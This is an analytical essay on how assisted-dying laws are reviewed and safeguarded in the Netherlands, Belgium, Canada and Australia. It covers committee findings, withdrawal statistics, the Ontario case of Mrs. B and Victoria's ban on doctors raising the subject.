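The committees made an adverse finding in one of the 110 reports. A woman in her eighties with chronic depression had gone to a clinic for patients whose own doctors had refused them. The clinic's doctor first met her three weeks before she died and saw her only twice, each time with relatives present. He was not a psychiatrist and did not consult one, yet "had not a single doubt" about her prognosis. The independent consultant agreed with him and missed the failing, which the committee found only after she had died.

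In another case, a patient refused all treatment after a suicide attempt and asked for an assisted death. The committee was "puzzled" that the doctor had agreed almost immediately, since the patient might still have accepted treatment. But it found that the doctor had met the criteria by the time the patient died.

Kim and Peteet later reviewed the same 66 summaries with another colleague to see how doctors had assessed capacity, looking for the four abilities that usually define it. In 36 summaries (55%), they found only an overall verdict that the patient had capacity, even for some patients with psychotic disorders. Only five summaries (8%) mentioned all four abilities. In one case, the doctors noted that not all the abilities were intact but still judged the patient to have capacity. The committees generally accepted the verdict of the doctor who carried out the assisted death.

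The summaries are much shorter than the files, so a doctor may have examined all four abilities without the published version showing it. Disagreement also does not prove a mistake, since an independent consultant is useful only if she sometimes disagrees. In a few cases, the first consultant had objected only until a specialist could see the patient. Still, a committee that has weighed a psychiatrist's objection can say so in a sentence or two, and 14 of the 16 summaries contained no such sentence. *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability*, a study of nine Dutch cases, also found that much depended on the doctors' own judgment.

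Van Veen and colleagues, a group of Dutch clinicians and ethicists, note that the published summaries cover few cases and exclude patients whom doctors turned down. They estimate that doctors reject about 95% of psychiatric requests. They also cite an internal report on 1,308 psychiatric requests to the specialist clinic, now called the Expertise Centre for Euthanasia. The clinic rejected 68%, and patients withdrew another 20%. Eight patients died by suicide after a rejection, so rejecting requests can also have irreversible consequences. A later study of summaries from 2015 to 2017 found no disagreements about capacity.

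The high rejection rate is good evidence that Dutch doctors do not simply approve psychiatric requests, but weaker evidence that they approve the right ones. Van Veen and colleagues acknowledge the concern that records of capacity contain little detail, and note that researchers have not yet tested these patients with a standard capacity interview. In a survey they cite, 65% of Dutch psychiatrists thought they could determine whether a psychiatric patient was competent to make such a request, 12% thought they could not, and 23% had doubts. The Dutch psychiatrists were more confident than Oregon's were in 1996, although the Oregon question was about a single consultation.

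### Good practice or lenient review

There are two plausible reasons why adverse findings are so rare. Dutch doctors may turn down doubtful requests and follow the rules carefully, partly because they know a committee will read the file. Or the committees may accept doctors' accounts too readily. The kinds of fault the committees found in 2025 fit both explanations. Six of the seven cases concerned how the doctor had carried out the procedure or the consultation, and the seventh concerned two psychiatrists who had not spoken to each other. Doctors may be better at judging patients than at handling complications, but a mistaken judgment about capacity is also much harder to see in a file.

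The figures do not include the share of faulty cases that the committees detect. If they catch one in ten, the seven findings imply about 70 faulty cases among more than 11,200, or 0.6%, which would still be a good record. If they catch one in a hundred, the findings imply about 700, or 6%.

Researchers could estimate this share by giving a random sample of approved files to a second panel that did not know the first verdict. The panel would have to record both whether the doctor's conclusion was reasonable and whether its members would have reached it themselves, because a panel asked only the first question might be as deferential as the committees. Researchers could also give the committees invented files with known faults and count how many of the faults they noticed.

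Neither test would reveal anything that the doctor had left out of the file. Someone would have to interview relatives, nurses and consultants in a random sample of all cases to find such omissions. For example, consultants do not always record whether they saw the patient alone, and a committee that reads only their reports cannot tell. The 23 interviews in 2025 led to seven adverse findings, but the committees had chosen those cases because something already seemed wrong. Interviews in 200 randomly chosen cases would provide far more information about the other 11,000.

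On present evidence, the low rate is a poor measure of the quality of psychiatric decisions, because the published assessments often did not address disagreements between doctors. This doubt applies less to most other cases. More than half of the 2025 reports concerned cancer, and Kim and colleagues note that there is less room for argument about whether a terminally ill patient will recover.

### *Mortier v. Belgium*

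Belgium has a single federal commission, the Euthanasiecommissie, which received 4,486 reports in 2025. The European Court of Human Rights considered the commission's independence in *Mortier v. Belgium*, decided in October 2022. Godelieva de Troyer, who was in her sixties and had suffered from depression for about 40 years, had an assisted death in 2012. Her son, Tom Mortier, learned of it the next day. The doctor who ended her life also co-chaired the commission, which reviewed the death and found nothing wrong.

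Belgian doctors reported each death on a form in two parts. The commission read the part without names, and opened the sealed part identifying the doctor and patient only if a majority voted to. This protected confidentiality, but members might not know that one of them was reviewing his own case. The Belgian government said that a member in that position would stay silent.

The court ruled unanimously that this was not enough to guarantee an independent review. It found that the lack of independence and the length of the criminal investigation that followed the son's complaint together violated the right to life. The court did not need to establish that the doctor had influenced his colleagues, because the rules had allowed him to review his own conduct.

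The European Court of Human Rights did not find that the death itself had violated de Troyer's right to life. Most of the judges considered the Belgian safeguards before death adequate. For patients not expected to die soon, these include a second consulting doctor and a wait of at least a month. The court also did not find that Belgium had violated her son's right to respect for his family life. Countries that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights can therefore allow assisted dying for psychiatric suffering, but they have to provide an independent review.

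The judgment left Belgium to decide how to correct the fault. The simplest remedy would be to show the members the names and make anyone involved in a case leave the room. Doctors would then lose their anonymity before the commission, which might discourage some from reporting. Dutch doctors already report without anonymity, since their committees can write to them or call them for an interview.

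### Deaths that doctors do not report

A committee can review only the deaths reported to it. To estimate how many go unreported, researchers take a sample of death certificates and ask the doctors in confidence what they did. Dutch research of this kind estimated that doctors reported 77% of cases in 2010. That share may have changed since 2010, but if it still applied in 2025, the 10,341 reports that year would have represented about 13,400 assisted deaths, and the committees would not have seen some 3,100 of them.

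Reporting was lower in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. A 2010 study by Tinne Smets and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, estimated that doctors reported only about half of the euthanasia cases there in 2007. The unreported cases less often involved a written request or a consultation with another doctor. A low rate of adverse findings among reported cases could therefore make the whole practice look better than it is.

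Reporting may also differ between regions. In 2025, 75% of Belgian reports were in Dutch, although Flanders has a little under 60% of the population. Assisted dying may be more common in Flanders, or French-speaking doctors may report a smaller share of their cases, and the commission's count cannot show which.

Most of the Flemish doctors who had not reported a case did not consider it euthanasia, so harsher penalties for failing to report would probably have had little effect on them.

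## Canada's waiting rules and a case of suspected pressure

Canada has removed the ten-day wait for assisted dying for people near death and introduced a wait of at least 90 days for people who are not. Canadian law calls the practice medical assistance in dying, or MAID. A doctor or nurse practitioner gives the drug in almost every case, and as in the Netherlands, no committee has to approve the death beforehand.

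### From ten days to none or ninety

Parliament legalised MAID in 2016 for people whose natural death was "reasonably foreseeable". Ten clear days had to pass between the patient's signed request and the death. The two clinicians who assessed the patient could shorten the wait if both believed that death or the loss of capacity was imminent.

In March 2021 Parliament removed the ten-day wait. The government argued that most patients had thought about MAID for a long time before they signed a request, and that the wait mainly prolonged their suffering. Some had refused pain relief during those days because they were afraid of being too drowsy to consent. The wait added a lot of suffering for them and was unlikely to change their decision. The argument is weaker for a patient who requests MAID after one terrible night.

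The same amendment, which followed a 2019 Quebec court decision, opened MAID to people who are not near death, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026). Clinicians now place patients in Track 1 if their natural death is reasonably foreseeable and in Track 2 if it is not. Track 1 has no waiting period and Track 2 has a 90-day wait, according to Parliament's Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying. Walter, the Oregon patient with pancreatic cancer, would probably be in Track 1 if he lived in Toronto, and could ask for MAID, pass two assessments and die on the same day. The law does not say how many months count as "reasonably foreseeable", so whether a patient must wait 90 days can depend on how a clinician interprets the phrase.

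The 90 days run from the start of the first assessment and give the assessors time to work and the patient time to think. If the assessment of a woman with multiple sclerosis begins on March 1, she cannot receive MAID before May 31. According to the Government of Ontario, the assessors can shorten this period only if they have finished their assessments and both believe she is about to lose capacity. They must also tell her about ways to relieve her suffering and offer her consultations with providers, such as a pain clinic or a disability service. At least one assessor must have expertise in her condition or consult someone who does.

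On both tracks, two independent clinicians must find the patient eligible, and the written request must have an independent witness. Just before giving the drug, the clinician must give the patient a chance to withdraw and must obtain consent again. Since 2021, a Track 1 patient who may lose capacity before an agreed date has been able to waive this final consent in writing.

Mental illness alone does not yet qualify anyone for MAID. Parliament first set this exclusion to expire in 2023 and has postponed the date twice, most recently to March 17, 2027. Magennis and Carlson (2026) recount the delays with dismay in *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion*. Bill C-41, which the government introduced in October 2026, would remove the expiry date, as a parliamentary committee had recommended in June. In *Dissenting Report*, three senators, Moodie, Wallin and Wells (2026),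 objected that the committee's process was flawed and its evidence poor, and wanted the government to put the question to the Supreme Court instead. Unless the bill becomes law in time, people whose only condition is a mental illness will become eligible in March 2027.

The bill would also let people with an illness such as Alzheimer's disease request MAID before they lose capacity, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026). Even if every condition in their request had been met, they would have to be suffering intolerably at the time they received MAID. Quebec already registers such requests under a provincial law, but acting on one is still a federal crime.

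### Requests and withdrawals in 2024

Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) covers 22,535 requests that reached an outcome in 2024. Of the people who made them, 16,499 died by MAID and 4,017 died of other causes. Assessors found 1,327 ineligible, and 692 withdrew their requests.

| Outcome in 2024 | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
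| Died by MAID | 15,767 (77%) | 732 (59%) | 0 |
| Died of another cause | 3,643 (18%) | 64 (5%) | 310 (34%) |
| Ineligible | 587 (3%) | 321 (26%) | 419 (46%) |
| Withdrew | 402 (2%) | 116 (9%) | 174 (19%) |
| All requests | 20,399 | 1,233 | 903 |

Patients withdrew about 2% of Track 1 requests and 9% of Track 2 requests. Track 2 would still have the higher rate, 5.9% compared with 2.8%, even if all 174 withdrawn requests without a recorded track belonged to Track 1 and all the other requests without one belonged to Track 2.

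The two groups are not alike, so the difference may not be due to the 90 days. Many Track 1 patients die before they have much time to reconsider. If Walter began to have doubts in his third week, he might die of his cancer before he told anyone, and he would be counted as having died of another cause. Track 2 patients have more time and have often been ill for much longer. About a third of Track 2 patients who received MAID had lived with a serious condition for more than ten years, compared with 7% in Track 1.

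Track 2 patients also receive offers of help that the law does not require for Track 1 patients. Suppose the woman with multiple sclerosis withdraws on day 60 because a pain clinic has found a treatment that works. The clinic changed her mind, but it could not have if she had died on day two. Another patient might withdraw because she expects the assessors to refuse her, since they refuse Track 2 requests far more often. Health Canada also counts requests rather than people, so a person who withdraws and later applies again appears twice.

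Comparing Track 1 withdrawals before and after 2021 would be a better test, because the ten-day wait ended that year while the eligibility rules for dying patients stayed much the same. But new reporting rules took effect in 2023, and Health Canada has since changed the year in which it counts a withdrawal. The most useful figure would be the number of Track 2 patients who withdrew after both assessors had approved them but before day 90, since only the wait was then delaying MAID. The annual totals do not separate these patients from people who withdrew in the first week.

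The 90 days may affect assessors' decisions more than patients' decisions. Assessors found 26% of Track 2 requests ineligible, compared with 3% in Track 1. Some of these refusals may depend on a specialist's opinion that would be hard to get in a few days. But people who are not dying also have more difficulty meeting the criteria, and assessors might have refused most of these patients even without a minimum period.

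### Mrs. B

An Ontario review committee described the death of a woman it called Mrs. B in *Navigating Complex Issues within Same Day and Next Day MAiD Provisions*. Schadenberg (2026) quotes the committee's account in *Woman killed by euthanasia wanted palliative care*. He directs the Euthanasia Prevention Coalition, which campaigns against assisted dying, and his summaries go further than the passages he quotes. He writes that Mrs. B's husband requested MAID for her although she did not want it, but the committee wrote that she had reportedly told her family she wanted it and then withdrew her request.

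Mrs. B was in her eighties and had suffered a reopened wound, a bone infection and respiratory failure after heart bypass surgery. She chose palliative care and went home with support from a care team. When she told her family that she wanted MAID, her husband contacted a referral service the same day.

An assessor saw her the next day. She reportedly told the assessor she wanted to withdraw her request because of her personal and religious values. She preferred to go into a hospice or palliative unit and have palliative sedation, in which doctors lower a dying patient's consciousness to relieve suffering.

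The following morning she went to a hospital emergency department, where staff noted that her husband had burnout. They found her stable and sent her home. Her palliative care doctor applied for a hospice place because her husband was no longer coping, but she did not meet the hospice criteria for end-of-life care. She was offered only an application for long-term care.

That same day her husband asked Ontario's MAID coordination service for an urgent assessment. A second assessor found her eligible. The first assessor questioned the urgency and the drastic change in what she wanted, raised the possibility of coercion or undue influence, and asked to see her again the next day. The second assessor refused, believing her condition made the matter urgent. The service then arranged a third assessor, who examined her remotely and also found her eligible. She died that evening, two days after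 her husband's first call.

### How the safeguards worked

The first assessor noticed most of the signs that a check for undue influence is meant to find. Mrs. B had reversed a decision she had attributed to her religious values, and her caregiver was exhausted. He had also made both calls, though this means little by itself because many dying patients are too ill to call. But Canadian law requires only that two independent clinicians find the patient eligible. Once the second and third assessors had done so, the first had no power to delay her death.

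A waiting period would have allowed the second visit, but Track 1 no longer had one. The ten-day rule of 2016 might not have helped, because two assessors could waive it if they concluded that Mrs. B was about to die or lose capacity. That conclusion would have been hard to reconcile with the hospital's finding that morning that she was stable, and with a hospice's refusal because she did not meet its end-of-life criteria.

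Nobody seems to have doubted her capacity, and she may well have had it. A person under pressure can, like Marta, understand her situation and reason clearly about it. Pressure was also hard to detect in the third assessment, because an assessor on a screen cannot easily tell who else is in the room. For this reason, the Dutch committees want the consultant to see the patient alone for part of the visit.

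Two critics, Schadenberg and a member of the committee, retell the case in detail, but neither reports what Mrs. B told the two later assessors. She may have changed her mind when the hospice place fell through, in which case her husband may have done nothing wrong. Someone who chooses MAID because she cannot get the care she prefers is in a different position from someone whose husband has worn her down, but both might tell an assessor the same thing. An extra day with the first assessor might have shown which was true of Mrs. B, but only a hospice bed, or a nurse to let her husband sleep, would have given her back the option she had asked for.

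According to The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, some committee members said that the MAID process does not require urgency, and most were concerned that there was no clear clinical reason for the assessments and the death to take place within one day.

### Finding another assessor

Canadian law does not prohibit patients from going to another assessor after one refuses them. Mrs. B's first assessor had not formally refused her, because Mrs. B had withdrawn her request, but the effect was similar. A clinician who wanted more time dropped out of the process, and another clinician stepped in.

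There is good reason to allow this, because an assessor may be inexperienced, mistaken or personally opposed to MAID, and a patient should not have to live in agony because of which assessor the service sent. But each new assessor also adds another chance of a mistaken approval. Suppose, for illustration, that each assessor independently reaches the wrong conclusion one time in ten. If the same two assessors must agree, they will wrongly approve 1% of the patients they ought to refuse. If a patient can call in a third and needs any two approvals, the figure rises to 2.8%, and with a fourth it is 5.2%.

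Under the same assumption, two fixed assessors would wrongly refuse 19% of patients who do qualify, and the option of a third would reduce this to 2.8%. Whether that option is worthwhile depends on how many applicants should be refused and how much worse a wrongful death is than a wrongful refusal. Real assessors are also not independent. A third assessor who knows that a colleague has already approved the patient, and who considers the case urgent, may find it harder to refuse.

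A rule could require later assessors to read earlier objections and answer them in writing. This might have changed little for Mrs. B, since the second assessor knew about the objection and went ahead. Another rule could let any assessor delay the death by 24 or 48 hours if they suspect pressure, which would have allowed the second visit. But it would also force some patients to spend their last two days in severe pain because of an unfounded suspicion, so it would probably need an exception for people with only hours to live. No such rule stops Marta from rewording her question until a chatbot gives her the answer she wants.

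### Fast deaths and Ontario's review

In 2023, 65 people in Ontario died by MAID on the day they requested it and 154 died the day after, according to the committee's figures. Together they made up 4.8% of Track 1 deaths. Some of these patients may have been within hours of a natural death, and some had probably considered MAID for months before formally requesting it. The figures do not show how many of these cases resembled Mrs. B's.

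A review team in the Office of the Chief Coroner of Ontario checks the file of every MAID death. The office's *2023 Medical Assistance in Dying (MAiD) Review Team Annual Report* explains that a team member also contacts a representative of the person who died to ask about any concerns. This is a useful addition, since Dutch committees usually rely on the doctors' reports. But the representative is often a close relative, and if there was pressure, may be the person who applied it.

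If the team finds a problem, it asks for more records or opens an investigation. The results can range from giving the clinician graded feedback to sending a report to the professional regulator, according to a presentation by the Office of the Chief Coroner of Ontario (2024). An investigation does not necessarily mean a clinician made a mistake, because a death in custody can also require one, as can a fall or fracture that contributed to a patient's decline.

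The committee that described Mrs. B's case is a group of experts from several fields, separate from the review team. The review team selects deaths that illustrate a particular difficulty, and the committee discusses them and suggests improvements. An earlier report in the series, the Office of the Chief Coroner of Ontario's *MAiD Death Review Committee (MDRC) Report 2024* (2024), says that the chosen deaths are not representative of most MAID deaths and that only a small number raise concerns, but that the themes are "not uncommon" in the team's reviews.

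Both statements can be true, but they don't show how common doubtful cases are. The committee could estimate the rate among fast deaths by examining all 219 from 2023, or a random sample, and recording how often an assessor had asked for more time. Even a low rate would not explain what went wrong for Mrs. B, and one well-documented case is enough to show that the rules permit such a death.

### Coelho's criticism and the official defence

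Coelho (2025), a family physician and member of the committee, stresses that its members hold diverse views. She argues that the coordination service and the clinicians should have urgently brought the palliative care teams back to support Mrs. B and her husband. She notes that same-day and next-day deaths occur most often in Western Ontario, and suspects that local clinicians' habits influence how quickly patients die.

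This is plausible, because 102 of Canada's 2,266 practitioners handled 38% of Track 1 deaths in 2024, an average of almost 60 each. One or two practitioners willing to act on the day of a request could noticeably change a region's figures. But a region might also have more fast deaths because its patients ask later, or because its clinicians can reach them sooner. Coelho's article does not distinguish between these explanations.

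Her example of a doubtful capacity assessment is stronger. Mr. C had metastatic cancer and had expressed interest in MAID before he became delirious. The team treating him confirmed that he no longer had capacity. A MAID practitioner withheld his sedation, tried to rouse him and asked him questions. He mouthed "yes", nodded and blinked. The practitioner concluded that he had capacity, arranged a second assessment by video and then provided MAID. Those responses might be evidence that he could express a choice, but they are hardly evidence of the other three abilities that make up capacity. He may still have wanted MAID, but the law required capacity unless he had already been approved and had waived his final consent.

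Another man, whom Coelho calls Mr. B, had signed such a waiver before his Alzheimer's disease grew worse. On the agreed day he did not recognise the practitioner, who decided not to talk to him before ending his life. The waiver lapses if a patient refuses or resists by words, sounds or gestures, but a patient has little opportunity to refuse if the practitioner does not speak to him.

The government says the criteria are strict and the safeguards robust. Health Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) suggests answers for the health minister, including one to questions about another of the committee's reports, on people with dementia who may be vulnerable to coercion. The note suggests replying that assessors cannot provide MAID unless they believe the person is capable, which addresses capacity but not coercion. The professional association of MAID assessors has developed a nationally accredited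 training programme. Training might help assessors recognise pressure, though Mrs. B's first assessor had already recognised it.

The note also says that nobody can receive MAID solely because they lack social supports such as housing. This is legally correct, since every patient must have a serious and incurable condition. The critics are concerned about people who have such a condition but might have chosen to live if they had received better care. A United Nations committee on disability rights went further and called for the repeal of Track 2, which it considers discriminatory. Of the people in that track who answered a question about disability, 62% said they had one.

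The best statistical evidence for the defence is that people who receive MAID do not come disproportionately from poorer or disadvantaged communities. This counts against the claim that poverty drives large numbers of Canadians to MAID. But Health Canada warns that it measured neighbourhoods rather than individuals, so a woman living on disability benefits on a prosperous street would count as coming from a prosperous area.

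Health Canada also reports that 74% of people who received MAID in 2024 had received palliative care, and only 2.5% had needed it and gone without. Mrs. B had a palliative care team looking after her at home, so a patient in her position would be among the 74%. The figures would not show that she had asked for a place in a hospice.

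## Victoria's ban on doctors raising the subject

In Mrs. B's case, the suspected pressure came from a relative. Legislators in the Australian state of Victoria also worried about pressure from doctors. Their 2017 law, in force since June 2019, forbids health practitioners to bring up assisted dying unless the patient asks about it first. Parliament has since voted to lift the ban, but the change does not take effect until April 2027.

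### What practitioners may not say

The ban applies to every registered health practitioner, including nurses and physiotherapists. While caring for a patient, they may not suggest assisted dying or start a discussion that is "in substance" about it. Handing over an unrequested leaflet would also break the rule, because the explanatory memorandum to the *Voluntary Assisted Dying Bill 2017* (2017) extends it to written information. A breach is unprofessional conduct, and practitioners can lose their licence for it, according to Moore, Hempton and Kendal (2020) in *Victoria's Voluntary Assisted Dying Act*.

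Suppose Walter lived in Melbourne and asked his oncologist what his end-of-life options were. She could tell him about palliative care but not about assisted dying. Moore and colleagues quote official guidance that gives almost exactly this question as an example of one that is too broad, because a request for information must be "specific and explicit". If she wasn't sure what he meant, she was supposed to ask open-ended questions until he made it clear. Once he asked directly about assisted dying, she could answer and return to the subject at later visits.

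There are ways round the ban. The oncologist could send Walter to the health department's web page on end-of-life care, which includes assisted dying. A hospital could also employ an adviser who is not a registered practitioner to raise the subject. The ban does not apply to relatives, friends or websites, so Walter's daughter could raise it as often as she liked.

### Why a suggestion might count as pressure

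According to the memorandum, the ban is meant to protect people who may be "open to suggestion or coercion" by practitioners. Suggestion is probably a more common risk than coercion. Walter depends on his oncologist to tell him how his cancer will progress and which treatments are worth having. If she mentions assisted dying unprompted, he may think she is recommending it or predicting that he will have a bad death, even if she only wanted to list all his options.

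The usual safeguards would do little about this, since Walter could sincerely tell the second doctor that nobody had pressured him. The initiation ban is unusual because it applies before the patient has made a request, and perhaps before he has formed the wish.

Moore and colleagues consider the ban unwarranted. They point out that some patients do not know enough to ask or are too uncomfortable to, and others expect their doctor to mention anything relevant. Saying nothing can also influence a patient. If the oncologist describes every option except one that Walter knows is lawful, he may conclude that she disapproves of it.

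They also note that the expert panel behind the law offered no evidence that doctors elsewhere had coerced patients, and even cited research suggesting that similar fears were unfounded. This criticism of the panel is fair but not decisive, because open coercion might lead to a complaint, whereas a patient swayed by a passing remark might never realise it.

New Zealand has a similar ban. A hospital specialist interviewed for *Health care providers' early experiences of assisted dying in Aotearoa New Zealand* called it "muzzling, stifling, censorship of clinicians". The specialist also found it contradictory to rely on clinicians to detect coercion by families but not trust them to avoid coercing patients themselves. The two positions are compatible, though, because people may be much better at noticing someone else's influence than their own.

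### Raising it alongside other options

Some Australian jurisdictions chose a less restrictive rule. *VAD telehealth reform an 'issue of equity'* (Talakovski, 2026) reports that doctors in Western Australia, Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory may raise assisted dying, but must also discuss treatment and palliative care. South Australia, like Victoria, lets doctors provide information only if the patient asks for it. Western Australia's expert panel had advised against copying Victoria's ban, saying that practitioners have a duty to keep patients fully informed.

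The less restrictive rule prevents a doctor from presenting assisted dying as the only option, but the doctor could still spend two minutes on palliative care and twenty on assisted dying.

The jurisdictions also differ on what doctors who object to assisted dying must do. In Victoria and South Australia, they may refuse to give any information about it. In the three places with the less restrictive rule, they must give the patient contact details for services that offer it. A Victorian patient may therefore have to think of asking, and then happen to ask a doctor willing to answer.

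### Evidence on the ban's effects

Most of the evidence comes from interviews. *Early experiences of the End of Life Choice Act 2019* (Dehkhoda, Frey and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from 2022 with 22 New Zealand practitioners who had been involved in about 230 assessments between them. Many objected to the ban there. Some had met patients who were already too ill by the time they thought of assisted dying, and some felt that withholding a lawful option made an informed decision impossible.

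A smaller number defended the ban. They thought it stopped doctors from presenting assisted dying as a treatment, which might unintentionally lead patients to see it as their best choice. But many of them accepted that some patients, particularly in rural areas, might never find out about assisted dying.

*Barriers to connecting with the voluntary assisted dying system in Victoria, Australia* (White, Jeanneret and Willmott, 2023) reports interviews with 32 family caregivers and one patient about the difficulty of finding a way into the system. The state's Voluntary Assisted Dying Review Board (2025) calls the ban "a significant barrier" to access. The Board also still hears of practitioners who ignored or obstructed patients' requests, or who caused delays because they did not know the law.

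Some of these problems have little to do with the ban, since a patient whose doctor ignores a request has already raised the subject. The board also reports that 171 applicants died before receiving a permit in 2024–25, and believes many patients apply very late in their illness. The ban may be one reason they apply late, but the board also mentions the emotional difficulty of facing a terminal diagnosis and the process taking longer than expected.

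These studies cannot show how many people never learned that assisted dying was an option. People who don't know about it do not apply, and their families are unlikely to volunteer for a study about applying. The campaigner Denton (2026) cites a recent Queensland survey that found two in three people did not know assisted dying was legal. There may be many such people in Victoria too, but the survey does not show how many would have wanted an assisted death or how much difference a doctor's silence makes.

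There is even less evidence about whether the ban prevents pressure. It reassured one New Zealand clinician that the decision had come entirely from the patient. But this shows only how the clinician felt, and neither the interviews nor the board's report identifies a patient whom the ban protected. Such a patient would be hard to find, because there is no record of suggestions that doctors didn't make.

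Researchers could ask people who applied for assisted dying in Western Australia whether a doctor was the first to mention it to them. The case for a ban would be stronger if those people were more likely than other applicants to have doubts later. It would be weaker if they were not, though doctors may raise the subject mainly with patients who already seem receptive, which could hide an effect.

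### The 2025 amendments

Victoria's parliament passed amendments on November 18, 2025 that remove what the Premier of Victoria (2025) called the "gag clause". Doctors and some other registered practitioners will be able to raise the subject. Conditions will apparently still apply, since an amendment in that day's record of the Parliament of Victoria (2025) refers to doctors, nurses, psychologists, and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health practitioners who start a discussion that does not comply with the act.

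The changes must take effect by April 19, 2027, according to Aroozoo, Florence and colleagues (2025) in *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025*, a parliamentary library note. NWMPHN, a Melbourne primary health network, tells practitioners on its advice page *Voluntary assisted dying* that the old rule applies until then.

Comparing applications before and after April 2027 would be a poor test of the ban. The same amendments also widen eligibility and shorten the minimum wait, so a rise in applications would not show how many people had applied because a doctor raised the subject.

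### Permits and assessor training

The ban is one of 68 safeguards in the Victorian system. Walter would have to make three requests, the second in writing, and two doctors would have to find him eligible. At least one doctor would need expertise in his disease, and at least one would need five years' experience after qualifying as a specialist or general practitioner. A doctor who could not decide whether he had capacity would have to refer him to someone with suitable training. His request would also have to be "enduring", which the memorandum distinguishes from an impulsive response to bad news.

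The first doctor then applies to the head of the state health department for a permit. She can write the prescription, which a statewide pharmacy service fills, only after the department grants the permit. Victoria therefore has a prior check that Oregon and the Netherlands lack. However, the department depends on what the doctors report, so it is better able to notice that an assessment is missing than that a patient is afraid of his son.

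The two doctors have to look for that kind of pressure themselves. White's *The Australian experience of safeguarding in assisted dying* reports that assessors across the Australian states must complete government-approved training and score at least 90% in a test. They are taught to speak with the person alone and explore why he wants to die.

Such training might have helped the Dutch consultants who failed to see patients alone. If Walter said in front of his daughter that he did not want to be a burden, a trained assessor would ask her to leave and then ask him what he meant. But a score of 90% shows only that the assessor knows she should do this, not how often she would recognise pressure in a real patient. Actors playing patients, some told to conceal pressure from a relative, could test this more directly.

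### The review board's figures

The Voluntary Assisted Dying Review Board receives forms at each stage and reviews every completed case. It also invites comments from families and the contact person each applicant appoints. In 2024–25 it recorded 837 applications, 634 permits and 389 assisted deaths. Thirty per cent of the people who received permits died without using the drug.

The latest figures, for the year to June 2026, show more than 500 assisted deaths. They made up 1.1% of all deaths in the state, compared with 0.3% in the law's first year, according to The Catholic Herald's *Euthanasia deaths in Victoria rise 400 per cent in five years* (2026). Practitioners gave the drug in 140 cases, up from 88 the year before. The present law allows this only when patients cannot take the drug themselves.

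The same annual report recorded that a bereaved partner died by suicide after taking a supply of the drug that the patient had never used. The Catholic Herald's *Victoria reports death after partner took unused assisted dying drugs* (2026) reports that the board found no evidence that the assisted dying process had contributed to the death, and concluded that the programme "continues to operate safely". A permit cannot control who has access to the drug once it is in someone's home, though the board's conclusion may be fair for the programme as a whole.

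White, who supports the Australian approach, writes that oversight bodies had found no case of an ineligible person being approved. This is reassuring about age, residence and diagnosis, which reviewers can check against records. It is much weaker evidence that patients weren't pressured, because if a patient hid the pressure from both doctors, the file would still look normal. Comments from families may reveal some of these cases.

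### New Zealand practitioners' complaint

The practitioners whom Dehkhoda and colleagues interviewed objected to more than the ban. They generally accepted that safeguards were important, but many thought the rules were too strict and the paperwork an unnecessary obstacle. One described repeated questions and multiple interviews as "a lot of hoops for sick patients to jump through".

All of them considered the six-month prognosis the hardest requirement to apply, because nobody can reliably predict when a patient will die. Many also questioned the need for consent on the day. One had heard patients say they refused palliative medicine in case it left them unable to give that consent. Some Canadians had refused it for the same reason during the ten-day wait.

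These are good reasons to take the complaint seriously, but much of the reply to it also comes from the interviews. Some practitioners found the final consent reassuring. Others had struggled to tell whether a request was genuine when a relative was the main contact, and in some cases the two doctors had disagreed about eligibility. Most practitioners had never met the patient before, so they had little to compare the patient's answers with.

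The participants had also all chosen to do this work, several because they had watched someone die badly. An assessor sees the burden of a safeguard whenever an exhausted patient has to answer the same question again. She seldom sees the benefit, because she may never know that a patient who withdrew had been under pressure. The people who administer a safeguard can therefore judge its burdens better than its benefits, though this does not prove that the benefits are large.

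Some of the burdens would be easy to remove. For example, if two forms collect the same information, the second adds no protection. Ending final consent would be much more serious, because the patient would lose their last formal opportunity to say no.

### The federal restriction on phone and video calls

A federal law also limits how Australian doctors can discuss assisted dying. In 2005 the federal parliament made it an offence to use a "carriage service", which includes phone, email, video and the internet, to counsel or incite suicide. The law was aimed at websites that encouraged people to kill themselves. No state had an assisted dying law at the time, and parliament did not define "suicide".

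Melbourne doctor Nicholas Carr asked the Federal Court to declare that the word "suicide" in federal law did not cover a lawful assisted death. In November 2023 the court ruled that it did. National Secular Lobby's *Why can't a doctor discuss assisted dying over the phone?* (2026) explains that federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law. The ruling therefore also overrides rules in Western Australia and Tasmania that had allowed remote consultations. Each offence under the federal law carries a fine of about A$364,000.

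Under Victoria's ban, the oncologist may discuss assisted dying once Walter asks. Under the federal law, she takes a legal risk if she discusses it with him by phone, even if he asked first. The federal offence requires an intention to counsel or promote suicide, so an ordinary conversation between Walter and his daughter would probably not qualify. AI advisers also reach their users through a carriage service, such as the internet, but it is much less clear whose intention would count.

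People who are too ill to travel bear most of the burden. Denton describes a man with motor neurone disease who lived 90 minutes' drive from the nearest available doctor. One journey, in 37-degree heat, left him and his wife humiliated and exhausted. Yet people in regional Victoria are 25% of the population but make 39% of requests, so the restriction has not stopped them from applying in large numbers, though it may stop some from completing the process.

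Mrs. B's remote assessment showed why meeting in person can be better. But the federal offence was not designed to help assessors detect pressure, and it also covers an email that only explains the procedure. A narrower rule could require each assessor to see the patient alone and in person at least once, and allow the other conversations by phone. Even that might be too difficult for a bedridden patient who lives hours from the nearest doctor.

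Attempts to change the law have so far failed. On August 11, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 74 to 12 to shut down debate on a bill that would have exempted assisted dying. A senator introduced another bill two days later, but it had not progressed by November. The governing Labor Party's conference backed reform in July, although the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, opposed it because of "the potential for misuse". In late October, the health ministers of Victoria, South Australia, Tasmania, Western Australia and the Australian Capital Territory asked the federal government to allow remote consultations. According to Talakovski, they argued that this would not weaken the safeguards in their own laws.

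## The review panel and the test for pressure in England and Wales

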